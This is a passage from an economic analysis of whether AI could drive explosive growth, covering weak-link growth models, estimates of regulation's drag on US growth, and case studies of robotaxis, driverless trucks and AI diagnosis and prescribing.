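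These numbers have changed between drafts. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the faster scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March version, while the slower scenario barely changed. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November 2026. The slower scenario is also delicate because it falls only just short of the condition for growth that keeps accelerating.

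Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he finished his article on weak links.

### Acemoglu's estimate and what has happened since

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist, made an earlier and much lower estimate in May 2024. He calculated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. As Liang Jie's *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (2026) explains, the method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about 20% of work and that firms would find it worth using for a little under a quarter of that, or 4.6% of all work. Multiplying that share by savings of about 14%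 gives 0.66%.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied within weeks. They disputed some of the data Acemoglu chose and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. The method is sensible for small changes, but its result depends heavily on the inputs. If AI affected a third of the economy and saved 30% there, the same multiplication would give 10% over the decade.

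Acemoglu's estimate is now best read as a forecast about the AI of 2024, which was much less capable than today's. Jones cites figures from the evaluation group METR showing that in mid-2024 the best models had about a 50% chance of completing a software project that takes a person 11 minutes. Two years later, they had the same chance with a project that takes a person 12 hours. The estimate also left out any discoveries that AI might help to make.

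*From AI boom to economic bust*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Korea Times, uses similar arithmetic. It argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that this would raise total output by "only 20 percent" because those sectors are about a fifth of the American and British economies. Care work, construction and hospitality would change little. If tasks are weak links, even 20% is too high. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between sectors and no movement of workers between them, output would rise by about 11%. But a 20% gain within ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the US rate.

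### Clancy's assembly line

Weak links could also slow invention. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy compared research to an assembly line where each worker does a different job and the slowest sets the pace. He based this on a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose an invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines did half of those tasks instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so inventions would arrive no faster.

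But people can retrain. If everyone displaced by machines moved to the half of the tasks that remained, each of those tasks would have twice as many workers and take half the time. Clancy then supposed that ideas get harder to find, so every task needs 1% more hours each year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they free supply just enough extra hours to keep progress steady. This would explain how growth could stay at 2% in the 20th century alongside constant automation.

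Besiroglu answered that output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. The weak-link model gives results in that range if the elasticity is high enough. If machines did three-quarters of tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone moved to the remaining quarter, output would rise tenfold with an elasticity of 0.4 and a hundredfold with 0.7. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, it would rise about sevenfold.

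A sevenfold rise would add about 10% a year if it took 20 years, but only 2% a year if it took a century. Besiroglu therefore argued that Clancy's case requires automation to be both incomplete and very slow, taking roughly a century. He also expected investors to focus on the tasks holding back the rest, since those would pay best. Clancy agreed, but pointed out that the same incentive existed throughout the last century without speeding up growth.

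### Slow adoption

Firms can take decades to start using a machine that can already do the job. Factories that ran on steam had to reorganise production, and sometimes move to a new site, before they could benefit from small electric motors placed around the building. Electricity took about 50 years to transform factories and homes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy as separate steps. The last step depends on how fast people and organisations can change their habits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, as it did with electricity. Jones borrows their phrase for his "business as usual" scenario, in which AI merely keeps growth at 2%. He thinks the outcome will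 probably fall between that and rapid acceleration. One of his examples is the self-driving car, which has still not fully arrived more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless cars.

AI may fit into existing firms more easily than electric motors did. A system that can read email, use a spreadsheet and join a call could take over a clerk's work without anyone rebuilding the office. But many firms organise their work in ways that make sense only for people. Gwern.net's *‘tech economics’ directory* mocks the results, such as software that clicks through screens designed for human clerks, and notes that a crisis can lead firms to abruptly adopt technology that has existed for years. New firms built around AI could prompt the same sudden adoption. Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, doubt that complete automation is the right goal, and report that a small but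 growing number of businesses, disappointed by attempts at it, are trying systems that work alongside people.

Slow adoption mainly delays AI's benefits, so it is a better argument for low growth over the next decade or two than over the century. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that period, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They think a more reasonable baseline is 4 to 5%, which would double incomes in 14 to 18 years.

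Moll and Imas say double-digit growth would require five things at once:

- Firms automate quickly in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and not mainly on things that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-assisted cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and technology takes off.

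A list like this can make the outcome seem less likely than it is, because the conditions are related. Technology that improved explosively would also make the difficult parts of the economy easier to automate. The second condition is the hardest to dismiss. It is Baumol's cost disease again, and it would apply even if firms adopted AI as soon as it worked.

### How fast automation would have to be

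Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's model but not its speed of automation. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they mostly predate AI that can learn many different tasks. McCluskey expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, and energy and other physical inputs would limit growth instead.

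Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same general way, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development in particular. Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invested in them. Adding them would help less than it seems, because machines in the model already replace people wherever they are cheaper, so digital workers would make a difference only at tasks that earlier machines did badly.

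The model itself gives a rough idea of how much speed matters. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer of them. If people do not improve at their tasks and labour's share of income stays steady, income per person grows at about the automation rate divided by (1 − *σ*). With an elasticity of 0.3, this means:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Time until half are gone | Growth in income per person |
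|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 41 years | about 2.5% |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 17 years | about 6% |
| 6.7% | 10 years | about 10% |
| 18% | 4 years | about 30% |

Explosive growth would thus require automation to proceed about ten times as fast as it has since 1950, and to keep that pace as the remaining tasks became harder. Besiroglu argued that computing power would go from being enough to automate 20% of tasks to being enough for 90% within a few decades. If that took 20 to 30 years and firms automated as fast as computing power allowed, growth would be 10 to 16% a year. Using the 2026 model discussed earlier, Davidson and colleagues likewise found that automation can overcome the bottlenecks if it is fast enough.

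The disagreement is mostly about robots. The METR figures show AI improving extremely fast at software, and McCluskey assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. He has some evidence, including robots that have learned dexterous tasks from general-purpose models. But his timetable leaves only about four years to design the machines, make them reliable and build them in enormous numbers. If robots come 20 years later than he expects, free remote work alone would produce something closer to the one-off gains of 19 to 48% calculated above.

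### When machines cannot do a task, and when the law forbids it

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to do for at least several more decades. They include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. Today's robots can't calm a frightened patient, and sports fans want to watch people. Rewiring an old house is also difficult for a robot, and many places require a licensed electrician, so even a robot that could do the job might not be allowed to. Kindergartens usually have to employ a minimum number of qualified adults.

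In a weak-link model, a task that machines cannot do has the same effect on growth as one the law forbids them to do, since a person still does the work at a person's speed. Jones and Tonetti's history of automation does not separate these two causes, because it records how much of each task machines did in a given year, not how much they could have done. Their rate of 1.7% a year therefore includes any delays the law has caused since 1950.

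For the same reason, GDP figures cannot settle the argument between Dourado and Jones. If AI keeps improving and growth stays near 3%, both can say they expected it. They disagree about what would happen if a legislature repealed the rules. Growth would rise soon afterwards if the rules had been keeping capable machines out of use, but if the machines could not do the work, repeal would change very little until someone built better ones.

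## How much regulation can slow an economy

Economists have tried to estimate from past data how much regulation slows growth, since they can't repeal a country's rules to see how much faster it grows. For the United States, their estimates range from no detectable effect to a reduction of about 2 percentage points in annual growth.

### Estimates from counting rules

Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto estimated that federal regulation slowed American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2012. They calculated that if the rules had been frozen at their 1980 level, the economy would have been about a quarter larger by 2012, or some $4 trillion. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that favours free markets, released the work in 2016, and an academic journal published it in 2020.

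Coffey and his co-authors measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all federal rules in force. Software then estimates how likely each passage is to concern each industry. They combined the counts with data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, using a growth model in which rules change how much firms invest in better products and methods.

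Rules may do more harm together than separately, which is a reason to study the total amount of regulation rather than individual rules. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, compare rules to pebbles thrown into a stream, where no single pebble affects the flow but enough of them will dam it.

A word count doesn't distinguish a rule about the size of a label from a rule that closes a market. It also leaves out state and local law, which includes nearly all zoning and most professional licensing. The Congressional Research Service sees "conceptual and methodological hurdles" in top-down estimates of regulatory cost, according to The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019). None of these estimates counts cleaner air or fewer deaths unless they raise GDP, so a rule that reduces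 growth can still be worth having.

Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, found a larger effect with a cruder measure, the number of pages in the Code, which grew from 19,335 in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. In their equation, the page count and tax rates can change both the trend of output and its movements around the trend. They estimated that regulation reduced growth by about 2 percentage points a year. Reason's *Regulations Make Americans $4 Trillion Poorer* quotes their estimate that output in 2005 was 28% of what it would have been under the rules of 1949. By the same estimate, American GDP in 2011 would have been $53.9 trillion instead of $15.1 trillion.

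That is hard to believe, because it comes to more than $170,000 a person, far above the figure for Singapore or Hong Kong, which regulated business lightly. American output per person has also grown at a steady 2% a year since around 1870, when there was much less federal regulation. Perhaps more education and research would have doubled that rate after 1949 if new rules had not cancelled the gain, but the two effects would have had to offset each other almost exactly.

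The estimate has also changed a lot between versions. *Regulation and the Macroeconomy* (Dawson and Seater, 2005) put output only about 10% below what it would have been. *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth* (Dawson and Seater, 2008) put the shortfall at 44% and the reduction in growth at about 1 point a year. The published version doubled that reduction in growth. *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson, 2020) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 points with data to 2016. The effect on TFP roughly halved, from 1.95 points to 1.

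The instability may be partly due to the equation's flexibility. The original procedure could estimate up to 46 parameters from 57 years of data, though the version that best fitted TFP used 23. Dawson acknowledges the danger of fitting noise, and the updated version uses only 15. But adding 11 years of data reversed part of the result. The harm from regulation shrank during the productivity slowdown of the 1970s in the original estimates but grew in the new ones. Dawson takes this as evidence of a closer link between regulation and the slowdown, though it could equally mean that the equation is unreliable.

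Productivity growth slowed again after the early 2000s, even though by 2016 the Code was growing at close to its slowest rate on record. Dawson suggests that the harm from old rules may build up, but concedes that the model may not capture this. The 0.8-point estimate is the more credible of the two because it draws on differences between industries as well as changes over time.

### Evidence of little or no effect

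Goldschlag and Tabarrok warn that figures from a single country over time, like Dawson and Seater's, show cause and effect only under strong assumptions, because many other things that might have slowed growth rose over the same decades as pages of regulation. They used RegData to compare 75 American industries from 1999 to 2013 and test whether the industries where regulation grew fastest lost the most "dynamism", meaning the rates at which businesses open and jobs appear and disappear.

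They found no significant harm. Startups had become rarer in lightly and heavily regulated industries alike. The result was much the same when they allowed rules two years to take effect, separated small firms from large ones, or counted rules on an industry's suppliers and customers. Some estimates even linked more regulation with more job creation. Tabarrok has often argued for deregulation, so the finding is unlikely to reflect a bias in favor of regulation.

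The estimates are imprecise, though. In the main one, doubling an industry's regulation is associated with a startup rate about half a percentage point higher, but the margin of error runs from 1 point lower to almost 2 points higher. The average startup rate was 10.6%, so a modest harm remains possible. The method also removes anything that affected every industry equally in a given year, and it does not cover state and local rules. Dynamism is also not the same as growth. Goldschlag and Tabarrok point out that a rule might make an industry smaller without changing how often firms enter or leave it.

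Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey measured regulation by the budgets of federal regulatory agencies rather than by page counts. They found no statistical support for the claim that bigger budgets slow GDP or job growth, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (2013). Budgets reflect enforcement, which page counts miss, but an agency with a small budget can still issue a rule that imposes large costs.

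The Canadian province of British Columbia cut its regulatory requirements by 37% within three years in the early 2000s. Its annual growth went from 1.3 percentage points below the national rate to an average of 1.1 points above it over the next five years. That is a change of just 2.4 percentage points, and deregulation probably caused only part of it, because the province also cut taxes and benefited from high prices for its raw materials.

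Differences between countries can be much larger. Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite figures showing that in the Dominican Republic, starting a simple firm costs 4.6 times the country's average annual income, while in the United States it costs 0.5% of the average annual income there. Rules that make starting a firm so expensive can keep a country poor, but the United States has no such easy gains left from making it cheaper.

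### Why American builders became less productive

National totals can hide large costs in a single industry, and construction is one of the best studied. *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (Garcia and Molloy, 2023) notes that construction is the only major American industry whose productivity has fallen on average since 1987. It also finds that unmeasured improvements in the quality of buildings are too small to explain the poor record.

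*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) tracks the number of homes built per construction worker from 1900. The number barely changed until the 1930s, rose quickly until about 1970, and then fell sharply. During the rise, it often grew faster than the number of cars built per car worker. This shows that homebuilding can become much more efficient, and the end of the rise coincided with the spread of local land-use controls.

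They propose that large projects attract more opposition, so builders keep their projects small to get permission. Two sites of a hundred houses are easier for one manager to oversee than a hundred sites of two, so the firms stay small too. Small firms then have less reason to pay for new methods, since they would use them on only a few houses.

Several facts fit this account. About 40% of workers in new single-family housing are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. Home builders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. If half of that link between size and productivity is causal, American home builders would be about 60% more productive with the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturing.

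The direct evidence on regulation is weaker. Land-use rules as strict as San Francisco's, rather than Atlanta's, are associated with just over 5% less revenue per employee at construction firms. Between 1970 and 2000, construction productivity fell by 40% while productivity in the whole economy doubled, leaving construction 70% below where it would have been had it kept pace. A 5% difference between cities explains little of that gap, but comparing cities could miss a loss that affected builders everywhere, such as one from an industry-wide lack of research.

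Construction of all kinds is 4 to 5% of the American economy, so even a 60% gain would directly add less than 3% to GDP, and only once. The indirect effects may be larger, because every industry uses buildings. D'Amico and colleagues cite an estimate that slow productivity growth in construction lowers annual US GDP growth by 0.75 percentage points, but that covers all causes of the slowdown, not only regulation.

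Land-use rules can also keep workers out of the cities where they would produce most. Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated that limits on housing lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. At that rate, growth of 2% with the limits would have been about 3.1% without them. They also calculated that looser rules in three productive cities would raise GDP by 3.7%.

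*Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Greaney's (2026) comment on that paper, reports errors in the original computer code. With the errors fixed, looser rules in the three cities lower output in the model. Greaney also found that the results depended on the unit in which the model counted people, which should make no difference. In a version without that flaw, looser rules raise output by about a hundredth of the original figure, or roughly 0.04%. Hsieh rejected an earlier form of the criticism in a referee's report, reprinted in the blog post *hsieh replies to greaney*. The 36% figure is therefore not a safe basis for an estimate, though zoning may still do substantial harm by raising rents, lengthening commutes and preventing homes from being built.

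### From percentage points to doubling times

Suppose that growth is 2% with today's rules and that removing them would add back the whole estimated cost.

| Estimate | Cost in points a year | Growth without it | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 2% | 35 |
| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto | 0.8 | 2.8% | 25 |
| Dawson's update | 1.4 | 3.4% | 21 |
| Dawson and Seater (2013) | 2 | 4% | 18 |

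An economy growing at 2.8% a year doubles in 25 years instead of 35, and after a century it would be more than twice as large as one growing at 2%. That would greatly improve people's lives, but 0.8 points is only about 3% of the gap between 2% growth and the 30% that counts as explosive. Even the largest estimate is about 7% of that gap.

Regulation may reduce potential growth by a fraction rather than by a fixed number of percentage points. A fall from 2.8% to 2% is a loss of 29%. If rules took the same fraction from an economy that could otherwise grow by 30% a year, it would still grow by about 21%, and output would double in less than four years. Using Dawson and Seater's figures, the fraction is half, which would leave 15% growth and a doubling time of five years.

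A rule's past effect on growth is a poor guide to its future effect, because the effect depends on what the rule prevents. A law that only doctors may interpret medical scans held back almost no output when no machine could interpret them, but the same law holds back more each time the machines improve. Regulation could therefore have taken less than a percentage point from growth in the past and still prevent most of the growth that AI makes possible, though only if it capped what AI may do.

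### A worked example of a legal ceiling

Suppose all tasks are equally important and workers are at first spread evenly across them. If the law reserves a share *f* of the tasks for people and AI makes the rest almost free, output in the weak-link formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 rises from 1 to *X*/*f*. Here *X* is the amount produced of each reserved task, which also starts at 1.

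If licensing keeps new workers out of the reserved tasks, *X* stays at 1 and output rises to 1/*f*. If everyone can move into those tasks, the whole workforce concentrates on a share *f* of the tasks, which raises *X* to 1/*f* and output to 1/*f*². The doubling times below are for a gain spread evenly over 20 years and exclude ordinary growth.

| Share of tasks reserved | Output if workers can move in | Years to double | Output if they cannot | Years to double |
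|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 10 | 2 times | 20 |
| 25% | 16 times | 5 | 4 times | 10 |
| 10% | 100 times | 3 | 10 times | 6 |

None of these cases reaches 30% growth a year. Growth at that rate for 20 years would multiply output by 190, which would be possible only if the law reserved no more than about 7% of tasks for people, even if anyone could take up those tasks. Keeping growth near today's rate is much harder than preventing 30% growth. To keep AI from adding more than 3% a year for 20 years, the law would have to reserve about 55% of tasks if it kept newcomers out of them, or 74% if it let newcomers in.

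Growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. If AI took over the unreserved tasks in 10 years instead of 20, every doubling time in the table would halve. With free entry and a quarter of tasks reserved, growth would be an explosive 32% a year for a decade before stopping at the same ceiling.

Restricting entry also changes who gains. In this model, nearly all income eventually goes to people doing reserved tasks, because everything else becomes almost free. With a quarter of tasks reserved, those workers earn 16 times their old income whether or not others can move into those tasks. If others can't, the other three-quarters of the workforce earns almost nothing from work.

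This is an illustration, not a forecast. It overstates the gains by assuming that AI can do every unreserved task, including physical ones, and that energy, land and materials never run short. It also understates them by assuming that AI gives no help to people doing reserved tasks, and that customers can't do without those tasks or buy them abroad. The results also depend on the elasticity. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, reserving a quarter of tasks would limit the rise in output to about sevenfold with free entry and 1.8-fold without it.

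### How much work the law reserves for people

Occupational licences are the easiest part of *f* to measure. Doctors, teachers, electricians and hairdressers are among the workers who hold them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that a little over a fifth of employed Americans have a licence. In a survey published in 2013, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that 29% of workers needed one, compared with about 5% in the early 1950s. Maria Koumenta and Mario Pagliero found that about 22% of workers in the European Union were licensed.

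If the law reserved everything these people do, *f* would be somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.29, output could rise about twelvefold with free entry and 3.4-fold without it. If those gains took 20 years, output would double about every 6 years with free entry and every 11 years without it. The actual doubling time would probably fall between the two, because many people could train as electricians or hairdressers within a few years, but becoming a doctor takes more than a decade and places are limited.

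Other rules add to *f* without appearing in the licensing figures. Some set a minimum number of staff, such as the crew of a train, and others require a person to hold a public office, such as judge. Even if these rules raised *f* to 0.4, output could still rise between 2.5-fold and sixfold. In this example, present licensing would therefore prevent growth of 30% a year from lasting 20 years, but it would not keep growth at 2 or 3%.

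Licensing figures may also greatly overstate *f*, because they measure the share of workers who are licensed, while *f* in the example is the share of work that a person must still do. A licensed teacher plans lessons and writes reports, and the law rarely forbids software from doing either. Suppose licences cover a quarter of jobs, but only a tenth of the time in those jobs is spent on tasks that need a licence. Then *f* is 0.025, and the ceiling is at least 40 times today's output. Energy, materials or the limits of AI itself would almost certainly stop growth before output reached that ceiling.

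Mandatory sign-off is harder to count. A pharmacist has to check a prescription, an engineer has to approve the plans of a bridge, and an auditor has to sign a company's accounts. European data-protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine. No standard statistic measures the share of work that such rules cover, and that share would not be enough to work out *f*, which also depends on how long the human check takes. If an engineer spends ten hours on a design today and could responsibly approve an AI's version in one, the rule reserves a tenth of the work for the engineer, but if the engineer has to repeat every calculation to avoid being sued, the rule reserves nearly all of the work.

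A law can also cap output by limiting something that production needs, even if it reserves no work for people. If planning rules froze the output of Dourado's four sectors, which make up about a third of GDP, total output could at most triple in this model, however productive the rest of the economy became. Energy is a far smaller share of GDP, but if the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else is 0.2, freezing the energy supply alone would limit total output to about 2.4 times its present level. That limit is lower than the one in the example of a law reserving a quarter of all tasks for people.

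## What has happened where capable AI met existing rules

A rule slows growth only if it stops people from using something that works. In driving, medicine and several other fields, AI can now do at least part of the job, and some governments allow it while others don't. If rules are the main obstacle, AI use should spread quickly where it is legal and start soon after a ban ends. If it spreads slowly even where it is legal, the cause is something else, such as cost, fear of lawsuits, a shortage of equipment or too little evidence of safety.

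### Driverless taxis in American cities

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 American cities, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026). Americans make roughly 700 million trips a day, so Waymo's share is about one trip in 10,000.

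Congress has never passed a national law on driverless cars, so permission depends on the state and sometimes the city.

| Place | Rule in late 2026 | Cities with Waymo service |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Texas, Florida | State allows cars with no driver | Phoenix, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Tampa |
| California | Two state agencies must each give permission | San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego |
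| New York | A driver must keep a hand on the wheel | None |
| Washington, D.C. | Testing only, with a safety driver | None |
| Minnesota | State law does not allow driverless cars | None |

Some permissive states allowed driverless cars long before the technology was ready. Nevada did so in 2011, several years before anyone had a car fit for public use. Texas did so in 2017, but Waymo did not offer rides in Austin until March 2025. For most of that time, capability and cost rather than law held robotaxis back.

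In New York, by contrast, Waymo can't sell driverless rides, though it has a permit to test up to eight cars with safety drivers in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing such rides outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because the legislature would not support it, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). Groups representing taxi and ride-hailing drivers had opposed it.

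In Washington, Waymo has tested cars with safety drivers for more than two years. A bill to allow driverless service there by 2028, with at most 200 cars per company and 800 in total, died in committee in November, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Minnesota's bill failed the same year after Republicans and Democrats disagreed about safety conditions. Waymo opened in snowy Denver in September, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026), so snow alone probably doesn't explain why it hasn't opened in Minneapolis. In both Washington and Minneapolis, the law keeps paying passengers out of Waymo's cars.

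Waymo needed approval from two California agencies to expand into San Diego. The motor vehicle department approved the expansion in 2025, but the utilities commission did not do so until 14 August 2026, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. Waymo was inviting its first San Diego riders by September, so the second permit had probably delayed the service by some months. The commission's decision also opened Sacramento, the rest of the Bay Area and the whole coast from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, but Waymo said it would expand into those areas only gradually.

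The likely reason is a shortage of cars. RTTNews puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 cars, or roughly 18 rides per car per day. Taxis and ride-hailing drivers in New York City carry around five million trips a week. If the state repealed its rule and Waymo sent its whole fleet there, it could serve about a tenth of those trips at that rate, with no cars left for its other cities. Today the size of the fleet limits Waymo's national ride total more than New York's law does. That will change as the fleet grows, and the closed markets may already be discouraging Alphabet from ordering more cars.

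Opponents defend the bans on grounds of safety and jobs. A Waymo spokesman said its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles, according to CBS News' *Maryland lawmakers don't authorize driverless vehicles before legislative session ends*. That is the company's own comparison, but the distance is long enough to make a large difference in injuries convincing. It is too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would average only one or two over the same distance. More miles will settle that, but the objection about jobs will remain, because a safer robotaxi replaces just as many drivers.

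Other rules limit the benefits of robotaxis once they arrive. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out that self-driving cars could free much of the space cities use for parking, but only if cities stop requiring builders to provide it. Without road pricing, people might also take more and longer car trips, and the extra traffic could cancel the time saved.

### China's pauses

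Chinese regulators have stopped the robotaxi industry's expansion twice in two years. In late 2024 they froze approvals for several months after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis from the technology company Baidu would put taxi drivers out of work. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stalled on Wuhan's streets. The government then suspended new licences for the whole industry, so no company could add cars, start a test project or enter another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

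Chinese cities began issuing robotaxi permits again in July, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports. In October the carmaker Xpeng won permission to carry paying passengers throughout Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this stage as the last major test before full commercial approval.

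Waymo's cars had a similar but milder outage in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), and no American authority halted the industry. Chinese and American regulation cause different kinds of delay. A three-month pause leaves a fleet that doubles every year about 16% smaller than it would have been, while a ban like New York's keeps the fleet in that market at zero for as long as the ban lasts.

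In April, Baidu's service was the largest in China, with hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities. Waymo had over 4,000 vehicles by September. Regulation can't explain the whole difference, because Chinese drivers earn much less than American ones, so replacing a driver saves less money in China. The Straits Times notes that China's two robotaxi companies with American share listings, Pony AI and WeRide, have yet to make a profit.

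### Trucks on highways and in mines

American rules require warning signs on the road around a broken-down truck, and a truck with nobody in it can't put them out. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) calls this requirement a de facto ban. In 2023 Waymo and the trucking company Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, but the Biden administration refused. The Trump administration gave Aurora a waiver in October 2025, which Aurora has to renew every three months and no other company can use.

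The rule was a serious nuisance but not quite a ban, because Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025, five months before it had the waiver. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, rather than any regulator.

A House committee voted 62 to 2 in May 2026 for a bill that would allow the beacons everywhere and create the first national rules for driverless trucks. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that the bill would not let any truck do anything new. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard, and juries would still decide who pays after a fatal crash. A manufacturer can therefore still have good reason to go slowly under a favorable law.

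Mines are a useful comparison because road-traffic law does not apply on private land. Mining companies have run driverless trucks commercially since 2008. The routes are fixed, there are few pedestrians, and drivers at remote sites are expensive. Yet the data company GlobalData counted only about 2,000 such trucks worldwide in 2024, a small share of the large trucks in mines. To use them, a mine has to reorganise its roads, communications and work, and its existing trucks may last another ten years. Much of the delay in adopting driverless vehicles on public roads would probably remain even without the road rules.

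### Diagnosis by AI

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that an AI system, MAI-DxO, could solve up to 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles for doctors. A fuller study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors, and 80% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 47%. It started from a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and revised its diagnosis as the results came in.

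The doctors worked alone with reference materials, whereas in a hospital specialists or a team would normally handle such cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that a second AI system stood in for the patient's file and could make up an answer when the file had none. When clinicians checked 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some of the "wrong" answers from doctors or the AI may have been right. The study did not measure whether any patient got better.

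A lack of evidence from real patients is now a major obstacle for the system. Microsoft expects major deployments in 2027. It also plans a study at a Boston hospital in which researchers will compare the system's advice with the doctors' decisions while patients receive their normal care.

Much of this ability is already available without a special deployment. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases. Anyone has been able to use GPT-5 since August 2025, and no law stops a doctor or a patient from asking it for a diagnosis. But a diagnosis does little good until somebody orders the scan, prescribes the drug or operates, and most of those steps need a licensed professional.

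### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah is experimenting with relaxing that requirement. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one named company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions. Federal law technically forbids AI prescribing too, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

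| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions | Prescribes eight acne creams and gels |
| Start | Around January 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| A doctor approves before the pharmacy sees it | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews afterwards | Next phase | Next 400 patients |
| A doctor checks only a sample | Final phase | At least 10% a month |

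In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They therefore agreed with an AI-recommended renewal in about two-thirds of all cases. Before the launch, Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The tasks were different, but the gap is a good reason to test with real patients.

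Nolla needs agreement of at least 95% to move to its second stage, and its system must never miss a reason to refuse a patient, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These conditions are also regulation, even though they come with a waiver. Some of the checking would happen without them, since Nolla's medical adviser called the first 100 patients critically important. Every prescription still carries a doctor's name, patients can still sue, and the companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover, so a company might keep doctors reviewing for a while even if the state stopped requiring it.

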